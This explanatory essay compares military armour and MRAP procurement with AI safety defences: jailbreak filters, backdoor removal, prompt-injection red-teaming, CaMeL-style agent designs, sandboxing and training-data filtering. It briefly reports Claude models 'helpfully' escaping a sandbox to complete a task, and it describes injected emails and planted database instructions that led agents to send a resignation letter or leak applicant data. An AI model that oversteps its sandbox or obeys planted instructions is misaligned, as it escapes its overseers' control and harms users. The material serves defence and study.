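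A real case took longer. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the findings and imposed export controls on 12 June, and the company suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The 19 days between the imposition of controls and the return of access include the government's review, and Anthropic gives no separate time for the retraining.

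### Repairing the model itself

A filter on a company's servers cannot protect a model that customers run on their own machines. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that a vendor could send these customers between major releases. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch consists of 50 extra lists, which the customer's software places before every input. Training sets the numbers in these lists directly, so they don't correspond to actual words. The patch adds about 200,000 numbers to the roughly 7 billion adjustable numbers in Llama-2-7B, an increase of 0.003 per cent, and leaves the original ones unchanged.

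Arif and colleagues trained the patch to make the model behave like a safer one. They first trained it to reproduce the safer model's answers. They then used pairs of answers, one from the safer model and one from the original, to train it to make the safer answer more likely. Imitation alone kept the writing fluent but improved safety only a little, while training on pairs alone improved safety but damaged the writing.

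The combination substantially reduced toxic text and brought gender bias close to the safer model's level. Written instructions to be safe or unbiased had little effect. The method needs a safer model to copy, though. It helps a customer who wants a better-behaved model but cannot stop one who wants to misuse it, because anyone who controls the machine can leave the patch out.

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses sabotage during training. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model refuses harmful requests as usual unless a secret phrase appears. A user who reports one bad answer may not know that the phrase exists.

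Patcher searches for the phrase in that one report. For each token in the request, it calculates how strongly a small change to the token would affect the probability of the bad answer. It then splits the tokens into high- and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the suspected phrase. The defender adds the phrase to other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them both with and without it. A penalty on changes to its other behaviour keeps the model useful for ordinary work. Gao and colleagues report that this removed the planted behaviour in several kinds of attack. An ordinary jailbreak involves no planted phrase, so Patcher addresses a narrower problem than the filters do.

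### Training against attacks that software finds

A company can build software to attack its own model and train the model on the results, without waiting for a report. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for its Gemini models. In the main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to send private information to an attacker. A real attacker would not know what else was in the inbox, so the attacking software looks for one message that works as often as possible across many invented users and secrets. An attack counts as successful only if Gemini issues the command that would send the information out.

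Google continuously runs these attacks against past, current and future versions and has used the results to train later ones. Shi and colleagues found that this training made Gemini harder to attack with no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks, although earlier research had often found such a loss. They also found more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because they were better at following instructions, including an attacker's. A company that waits for its next model instead of adding defences may therefore find that model easier to attack.

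Shi and colleagues still say such training is not enough by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack. They want defences at each level, from the model to the hardware it runs on. Sharma and colleagues had less success with jailbreaks. In their early experiments, training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as when the task moved from text to code, which was one reason they turned to filters.

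OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model by trial and error to attack the agent. The attacking model tries each idea in a simulator and receives a record of what the agent would have done, including the agent's reasoning. This gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see that reasoning.

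In one case, the attacking model placed an email in a simulated user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and delivered it to every Atlas user. It also strengthened the safeguards around the agent. The company gave no attack success rates before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

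### What the added protection costs

Armour reduced the payload a Humvee could carry and wore out its parts. Similarly, added defences use an AI company's computing power and prevent users from getting some of the help they want.

The filters of January 2025 increased a model's computing by almost a quarter, which happens to be about the share of the Humvee's payload that an armour kit took up. The Humvee's armour then became heavier with each new threat, while the filters' extra computing fell to about 1 per cent in a year. A steel plate has to be thick enough to stop a fragment, but engineers can often find a way to do the same calculation with less computing.

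Wrongful refusals have been harder to reduce. The average rate is low, at 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, but these refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that they increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. When Anthropic tested rapid retraining, wrongful refusals on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The filter introduced in response to Amazon's findings also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

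Anthropic accepts some of these refusals on purpose. It sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past a filter still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system blocked almost all biology questions at launch and passed them to a less capable model. The company argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

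Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In August 2026 the company reported that the new filter diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. People could ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

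### The charge that this is only patching

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of a more powerful model and noted how quickly its restriction on cyberattacks had failed. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told the magazine that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

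The company answered Amazon's findings more fully after testing other models on the same tasks. All of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The company thought the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and given an attacker nothing new. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June 2026.

This is a good answer about harm, since an attacker gains little by breaking into one model to get what others provide freely. It is less reassuring about the filter, which should have blocked the request and did not. Anthropic also decides where the safety margin ends itself, so it has some freedom to call a failure minor.

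A shared standard would reduce that freedom, and Anthropic is drafting one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could learn it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower.

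Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because any scanner can detect the flaw.

The developers reply that patching is how security normally works. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but it expects its fixes to accumulate because training a filter against one kind of attack has often helped against others.

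Even so, Anthropic's plans allow for periods when the defence fails. In May 2025 it estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

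## Position two, the vehicle: replace the flat-bottomed truck with the MRAP

The Marine commanders who asked for MRAPs in February 2005 did not think a better armour kit would solve their problem. A kit adds steel and glass to a Humvee, but the truck underneath is still low, flat-bottomed and light, which leaves it vulnerable to bombs under the road.

*Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* (Gayl, 2008) sets out the commanders' case for skipping further armour kits and the M1114 and going straight to vehicles designed from the ground up to survive mines. Franz Gayl was a civilian science adviser at Marine headquarters who had also advised the Marine-led command in western Iraq. He quotes many internal documents, but he was an advocate for the vehicle, and his superiors' guidance kept him from interviewing the staff he criticised.

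### How a blast from below reaches the crew

An explosion under a vehicle sends up fragments, throws the vehicle upwards, and produces a pulse of air pressure that can damage the lungs and ears. Gayl quotes a 1996 article by Wayne Sinclair, a Marine engineer who had lived in South Africa. Sinclair wrote that large mines had thrown five-ton trucks upwards at well over 100 times the acceleration of gravity, enough to break a neck or a spine.

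Three features of the MRAP reduce these effects:

- **Shape.** A flat floor meets the rising blast square on and absorbs much of it. The sloping sides of a V-shaped hull turn much of the blast outwards.
- **Height.** A blast weakens as it spreads. Duncan Hunter, the congressman who had pressed the Army over steel, said that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes 16 times the impact of one four feet off it. He was squaring the ratio of the heights, which gives only a rough guide, since the soil and the hull also matter.
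- **Mass.** If a blast gives a vehicle of mass *m* an upward push *I*, the vehicle leaves the ground at a speed of *I/m*. The height it reaches depends on the square of that speed, so doubling the mass cuts the height to a quarter. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni (2010), in *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, give a weight of 12 to 25 tons for a typical MRAP, against 6 or 7 for a fully loaded up-armoured Humvee.

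Thicker plate under a Humvee can stop more fragments, but it does little about the other two effects. The Department of Defense Inspector General estimated that the kit the Army sent to Somalia was too weak for nearly two-thirds of the world's anti-vehicle mines. Kits worked better on cargo trucks, which ride higher and leave room underneath for plates that deflect the blast. An Army official also told the auditors that a well-engineered flat hull might protect its crew. The case against adding armour therefore applied to the Humvee in particular.

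### From Rhodesia to the bomb-disposal teams

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, developed mine-resistant trucks during its bush war of the 1960s and 1970s. Its army had to use hundreds of miles of remote dirt roads that it could not reliably clear of mines each day, so it built trucks that could hit a mine, protect the people inside and return to service after repairs. South Africa began work on its own vehicles in the early 1970s and improved the design.

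The crews of these trucks sat in shock-absorbing seats with four-point belts. The wheels and other parts beneath the hull broke away in a blast, so they transmitted less of its force, and mechanics could replace them in the field. Some hulls held a tank of drinking water in the bottom of the V, which helped cool the explosion if the outer armour broke. The Inspector General credits such vehicles with cutting mine injuries by 60 to 70 per cent and almost eliminating deaths.

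Mines in Somalia struck at least 8 American vehicles and 16 Americans between December 1992 and March 1994, according to Sinclair. Zimbabwean troops in the same operation drove 1970s mine-protected trucks and had no mine casualties.

The US Army bought a few mine-protected vehicles for Bosnia and Kosovo, but in May 2001 its headquarters stopped an effort to buy more. Gansler and colleagues report that fewer than two dozen MRAP-type vehicles were used in Iraq from 2003, mostly to clear roads and dispose of bombs. Marines asked for 27 more for their engineers in December 2003 and received the first in October 2004. In April 2005 a Pentagon task force paid for another 122, to be shared among the services' bomb-disposal teams. The vehicles soon became known for keeping their crews alive.

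### The request of 17 February 2005

Commanders had been asking for better vehicles since the first summer of the war. According to Lamb and colleagues, a military police commander requested armoured security vehicles, which were lighter than MRAPs but similar in design, in June 2003, and others began asking for MRAPs that September.

The Marines' formal request took longer. Majors Roy McGriff and Gert DeWet drafted it, and a copy reached the Marine Corps' purchasing office in November 2004. The office asked manufacturers what they could offer and found nine potential suppliers. It planned to have the first vehicles in Iraq within 18 months, by March 2006.

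Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, deputy commander of the Marine force in western Iraq, signed the final version, which called for 1,169 vehicles, including 759 for general combat use and 229 to carry troops. On 29 March 2005 McGriff presented the idea to a safety board of senior Marine generals. The board's minutes record that its chairman, General William Nyland, favoured mine-resistant vehicles and ordered a study of replacing the Humvee with one. Lieutenant General James Mattis, who ran the command responsible for such requests, told the meeting, "That's exactly what we're going to do," according to Gayl.

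The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone carried out the study. In June the head of the Marine Corps, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq with an M1114, which meant 1,809 trucks at a cost of about $415 million. Lieutenant General Wallace Gregson, who commanded Marine forces in the Pacific, replied that the Marines needed more than M1114s. Mattis's staff nevertheless stopped work on the MRAP request after a progress briefing on 8 August, where they reported no problems. Nobody rejected the request, but an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006. Hagee later told the auditors that he had never meant his decision to stop the request.

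Lamb and colleagues say that the Marines decided to wait for a future vehicle that would combine mobility and protection better than the Humvee or the MRAP. The Inspector General's account contains no such decision, at the March meeting or later. Gayl's account may connect the two. He describes a working group that discussed meeting the request through existing programmes, including the one that became the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), the planned successor to the Humvee. Hope for a better truck probably weakened support for the MRAP, but the records show that staff let the request drop without formally choosing to wait.

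Gayl believes the staff saw the MRAP as competing with their own programmes for money. His documents do show that the working group talked mainly about funding, and that a logistics analyst thought the request should not count as urgent. Staff also had a comparison of ten armoured vehicles on the market. All ten met the request's basic protection standards better than the M1114 did, and several were better even against roadside bombs, the threat the M1114 was supposed to handle.

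### The Marines' defence

Marine leaders defended the M1114 as the right choice for the threat in 2005. Hejlik made the same argument in a July 2007 memorandum. He told the auditors that the M1114 had been good enough when he signed the request, that he had expected insurgents to find a way to defeat it, and that he had wanted MRAPs within two to five years. The auditors replied that the request itself listed MRAPs as an urgent need with the highest priority.

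Mattis's old command also pointed out that the M1114 factory was already running, while no company could build MRAPs in large numbers. The order for 122 bomb-disposal vehicles took 13 months to complete. Even in 2007, with far more money available, four of the nine companies that won contracts delivered late or failed to meet the requirements.

The Inspector General accepted that the capacity did not exist in 2005, but argued that companies would have built it if the Marines had approved and funded the request. A later order lends some support to this. In May 2006 the United States ordered a related vehicle for the Iraqi army from American factories, and the first arrived 90 days later. But that order was for only about 600 vehicles and used a design already in production.

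The shortage of capacity justified buying M1114s in 2005, but it didn't justify dropping the MRAP request, because the Marines could have bought M1114s while manufacturers prepared to build MRAPs. At Gayl's estimate of $500,000 to $1 million each, 1,169 MRAPs would have added between $585 million and $1.2 billion to the cost of the M1114s.

### Approval, money and Robert Gates

Marine commanders in western Iraq tried again in 2006, this time through a process that served all the armed forces. They asked for 185 vehicles in May and another 1,000 in July. US Central Command, which ran the war, endorsed the full 1,185 on 26 October, and the Pentagon council that rules on military requirements then approved them. The Marine Corps' purchasing office invited bids on 9 November. The official requirement then grew quickly:

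| Date | MRAPs required |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1,185 |
| February 2007 | 6,738 |
| May 2007 | 7,774 |
| September 2007 | 15,374 |
| October 2009 | 22,882 |

The MRAP was approved without enough funding. In March 2007 two generals told the House Armed Services Committee that the services had not put the vehicles in their budgets. Robert Magnus of the Marines testified that MRAPs could cut casualties by perhaps two-thirds. Richard Cody of the Army said that his service had a valid requirement for only 335 when it prepared its latest request for war funding. Gene Taylor, a Democratic congressman, complained that the Army seemed to be dragging its feet.

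Gates became Defense Secretary in December 2006. When he gave the MRAP top priority the following May, he called for "any and all options" to speed up production. He also set up a task force that put the people who could settle each problem in one room. General David Petraeus, then the commander in Iraq, later called Gates's direction a key catalyst and said the troops could have had the vehicles sooner.

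Gates said in 2009 that the Pentagon's normal procurement programmes aim for a 99 per cent solution over several years, but that wars like the one in Iraq need "75 percent solutions over a period of months". McGriff had similarly described the MRAP as an 80 per cent solution that would serve until the JLTV was ready. The Army's generals had defended armour kits on the same grounds in 2004. They all wanted an adequate solution quickly, but they disagreed about whether a Humvee with added plates was adequate.

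Lamb and colleagues conclude that the delay came from the system for deciding what the military needs, not the system for buying it. The dates support this conclusion. Twenty months passed between Hejlik's request and its endorsement in October 2006, but the call for bids followed within two weeks, and the services had more than 10,000 MRAPs in the field by December 2008. Lamb and colleagues blame a military culture that expected wars against insurgents to be short and preferred equipment suited to every kind of war.

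Gansler and colleagues also say the delay came before approval, but they give the ordinary purchasing system less credit for what followed. Officials could postpone or work around many of its steps only because Gates and Congress backed them. Some of the paperwork due before full production was still unfinished after production ended.

### Building thousands of trucks at once

The programme's managers set basic standards for protection and driving, and left the design to the manufacturers. They gave contracts to nine companies and ordered vehicles from some before testing was complete. This saved months, but some of the trucks they bought never reached a war zone. Oshkosh, an experienced military manufacturer, built 100 that failed to meet the specifications, and the Pentagon passed them to the Border Patrol and the FBI. Another company, Protected Vehicles, delivered 11 of the 60 on order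 and went bankrupt.

If the managers had ordered based on reputation, they would have missed their most productive supplier. They at first considered Navistar a risk because it bolted its cab and chassis together instead of using a single hull. But its truck passed the tests, and Navistar increased production faster than anyone else and won the most orders, totalling 6,440 vehicles.

Steel and tyres were scarce, as steel had been for the kits. In June 2007 Gates gave the MRAP first claim on scarce materials, which left other military programmes short of steel. The Pentagon also committed $200 million to expanding the supply. Manufacturers kept staff at the Army's test site in Maryland so they could change vehicles on the production line as soon as a test revealed a fault. About 6,600 MRAPs were in the field by July 2008, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected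 Vehicles* (2008).

### What the MRAP cost

The Pentagon reported that 6 per cent of people in MRAPs became casualties when attacked, against 22 per cent in up-armoured Humvees, although the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later questioned how many lives the change of vehicle had saved. The price of the added protection was high. Lamb and colleagues give these figures for each option:

| Option | Approximate cost per vehicle |
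|---|---|
| Armour added to an existing Humvee | $14,000 |
| Up-armoured Humvee | $200,000 |
| MRAP | $600,000 to more than $1 million |

By the end of the 2009 budget year, the Pentagon had spent $26.8 billion on just over 16,000 MRAPs, or about $1.7 million each. At first it sent them all to the war by air, which cost about $160,000 per vehicle, compared with $20,000 by sea.

Lamb and colleagues call the MRAP "more than a bargain", partly because replacing a casualty is expensive. They put the average cost at $500,000 for an enlisted soldier and $1 million to $2 million for an officer. This argument is weak even by their own figures. At $500,000 each, a $25 billion programme would have to prevent 50,000 casualties to pay for itself, and they count 4,221 American deaths in Iraq up to the end of 2008. Including the wounded and the higher cost of officers narrows the gap, but the case for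 the MRAP depends much more on the value of the lives saved. Lamb and colleagues also argue that fewer casualties would have helped maintain public support for the war.

The MRAP's height and weight protected the crew but also limited where it could go. It could not get down many narrow city streets, handled badly off-road, and was too heavy for 72 per cent of the world's bridges. It used about a third more fuel per mile than an up-armoured Humvee, which meant more supply convoys on dangerous roads. It also did not fit on the ships where the Marines store equipment for future wars.

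MRAPs also rolled over easily, as armoured Humvees did, sometimes because the edge of a country road gave way under them. Three Special Forces soldiers drowned in Afghanistan in 2008 when theirs rolled into a river. MRAPs were also tall enough to touch low power lines, which could give the crew an electric shock.

### Adding armour to the replacement

The V-shaped hull deflected blast from below, but EFPs usually struck from the side. Hejlik had anticipated this and requested vehicles that could take extra armour. As insurgents used more powerful weapons, the military added that armour, which made the MRAPs even larger and heavier. By late 2008 the Pentagon had also begun a second programme, MRAP II, for vehicles with better protection from the start.

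The heavy MRAPs built for Iraq struggled in Afghanistan, where roads were poor or missing. In June 2009 the Pentagon ordered a smaller version, the M-ATV, from Oshkosh, whose first MRAP had failed. Meanwhile, the Marines fitted the M-ATV's suspension to MRAPs they already had, at about $160,000 per vehicle. They aimed to have 1,400 of these in Afghanistan by February 2010.

These changes and the number of manufacturers left the military with 35 to 40 versions of the MRAP, which complicated repairs and the supply of spare parts. The new design had removed the Humvee's main weakness against bombs under the road, but the military still needed to modify vehicles already in use in the war.

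### Humvees and MRAPs side by side

The 1,169 MRAPs Hejlik requested would have replaced fewer than a third of the Marines' 4,000 or so Humvees in western Iraq. Gayl explains that the MRAPs were for the most dangerous work, especially long convoys on main roads, while Marines would continue to patrol cities and rough country in M1114s. In September 2006, just before the Pentagon approved its first large MRAP purchase, the Marines received another $557.5 million for up-armoured Humvees.

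The later and much larger programme did not remove the Humvee either. According to Feickert, the Pentagon planned in late 2007 to replace most, but not all, of its up-armoured Humvees in Iraq by the 2009 budget year. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) lists both the Humvee and the MRAP among the military's current tactical vehicles. The Army also kept developing improved versions of its light trucks. The DOD Inspector General began a series of audits of that work after receiving information that raised doubts about how the Army had tested the Humvee against mines and IEDs.

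Within months of Gates's order, Pentagon officials told Congress that the MRAPs would probably go into storage after the war, because the service chiefs thought them too large and heavy for mobile forces. By 2009 the Army planned to keep 2,675 in operational units, 1,400 more for clearing roads and about 750 for training. It expected to store most of the rest, more than 7,000 vehicles. The Marines planned to keep 800 of their 2,225 with fighting units.

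Some Marine officials had preferred to wait for the JLTV, which arrived long after the crisis in Iraq. When the Marines let the MRAP request lapse in 2005, the JLTV was at least seven years away. The Army chose Oshkosh to build it in 2015, and soldiers received the first ones in 2019. In May 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and the chief of staff, General Randy George, announced that the Army would stop buying both the JLTV and the Humvee.

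## Position two, the AI system: build it so that the attack cannot do its harm

When a bomb exploded under an MRAP, the hull sent much of the blast out to the sides. Researchers who want to redesign AI agents have a similar aim. They assume attackers will sometimes deceive the language model, and they build the system around it so that a deceived model can do little damage.

A model takes in instructions and data as one stream, so a filter has to detect attacks from their wording, and it will sometimes be wrong. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1 per cent that gets through. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

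Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter rule. Once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this rule, so they ask which narrower agents can.

### Planning and reading with separate models

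In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. It stores its answer under a label. The privileged model never reads the answer, but can use the label to tell the system to display or send it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, pointed out a gap in the quarantined-model design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and someone who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different one. The agent then follows its plan correctly and sends the document to the attacker.

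Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Willison explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only that request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends a reminder there.
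2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted. The privileged model never sees it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and may return only an email address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rule for that tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

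Suppose the latest email is from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the model has no tool for forwarding email, and the program has no line that does so. The model can at most return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter then asks the user to approve the unfamiliar recipient. If the user approves without looking, the attacker receives only a one-line meeting reminder.

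CaMeL protects the user by writing the program first, so that the agent can take only the actions in a plan based on trusted information. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. The tags and rules then control which data may go into those actions.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals involving office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks, and attributes many of the failures to CaMeL's default rule of treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

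Unprotected models score higher. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 78 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73 for Claude Fable 5, which refused many harmless tasks. But CaMeL's 67 per cent comes from a different test in 2025, so the gap between it and these scores does not measure how much the protection lowers performance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised ones. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so developers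 must describe the format of every tool's results in advance.

Those tests used CaMeL's fixed plans but none of its rules about data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching the rules on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. At least for banking, these later measurements show that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 review, was too generous in describing CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. CaMeL is also much slower than defences based on filters or written instructions, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

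### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in text from a website without noticing an instruction inside it, the privileged model treats that instruction as the user's own. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not check what the agent tells its user. If a document contains a false instruction to forward a file to the finance department, the agent's summary may repeat it, and the user may follow it.

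Someone also has to write the rules, decide which recipients are trusted and keep the list up to date. Every gap in the list produces another request for approval, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that users who see too many of these requests start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that even he finds such policies hard to think through.

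Tracking data is also difficult. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak secrets through lines of a program that its interpreter skips, because the interpreter updates its tags only on the lines it runs. They also found that CaMeL can rerun a program after blocking it, without tracking what each block reveals. Each block reveals only one yes-or-no fact, but an attacker who can cause enough reruns can piece together a whole secret.

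They built an alternative in which every value carries a label that each step of a program passes on. They then proved, with each step checked by computer, that secret data cannot affect public results except through whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted data and trusted results, unless the program contains an explicit exception that a reviewer can inspect. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way completed about as many as CaMeL did without its data rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

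Another gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill et al. set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second agent searched a database and gave the records to the first, which passed a summary to the third to send. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the third received it in a message from the first agent, which it treated as its user. The third agent then emailed the summary to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

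Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this problem arises in any group of agents where one agent can read untrusted text and users can ask for any ordinary combination of that agent's tools. If the agent has a subordinate, some request will lead it to read the text and base an instruction to the subordinate on it. If it has only a superior, some request will lead the superior to collect the text and send it back to the agent in a second instruction. Either way, an agent ends up taking instructions from whoever wrote the text, even though every agent follows CaMeL's design.

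Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
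| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that beat CaMeL in individual agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. The separate channels reduced performance on AssetOpsBench by only a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

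### Six simpler designs

A developer who knows what an agent is for can often protect it with simpler defences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including Willison's two models and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. Each prevents some attacks by restricting what the agent can do.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
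| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Choosing the next action from what it has read |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads without tools | Plans that depend on the content of the text |
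| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the system reads anything untrusted | Steps that the program did not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the user's exact words |

Map-reduce suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, an instruction planted in one could make it send out others. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done that anyway by sending a fake invoice.

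Fixing the plan in advance gives only partial protection. When a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, a planted calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. An assistant allowed only to find and move files could still move private ones into a public folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore advise developers to combine these designs with ordinary precautions, such as running the assistant in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer.

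In one proposed design for an agent that answers questions from a company database, the model writes the query and the analysis code without ever seeing the data. An instruction planted in the database then can't deceive the model. However, the agent can no longer check whether the results answer the question and try again if they don't.

### What Anthropic has put into its products

Anthropic has built limits of this kind into its Claude products. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes how the company runs agents in sandboxes and virtual machines and restricts the files they can open and the outside addresses they can contact. Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if passwords and other credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it. This holds whether the threat is an attacker, the user or the model itself.

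The model can be dangerous even without an attacker. Anthropic says Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs after failures at the boundaries and along permitted outgoing connections. A fixed limit protects only if engineers put it in the right place and build it correctly.

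A sandbox controls what an agent can reach, while CaMeL also controls which data may go where. Tallam and Miller note that if a sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can still email out private information. Anthropic's own account shows why limits matter more as agents improve. Failures have become less likely, but the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, an idea it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

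### When the user is the attacker

Separating instructions from data does nothing against a jailbreak, since CaMeL would plan whatever the user asked for. The nearest equivalent to a redesign is to train a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, so a user who gets past its refusals finds nothing useful.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. It mainly concerned models that anyone can download and retrain, where a company cannot keep a filter in place. Attackers could usually undo such a model's extra training to refuse questions within a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers.

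The team removed the relevant documents before training began. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. The stronger version of the filter removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the total. The weaker version removed the same documents from the main training data, but in the final stage of training it used a classifier to keep the harmless ones. The search and the classifier together took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

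They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtered-out documents. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on that set, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder test in which the choices never appeared side by side.

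The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their scores on other subjects did not fall. When the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier protections. Those protections had failed quickly even when the further training used only general encyclopedia text.

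Ten thousand steps is a strong result compared with earlier work, but still only a modest obstacle to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' own attempt took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and they point out that an attacker who can run the first hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The public dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

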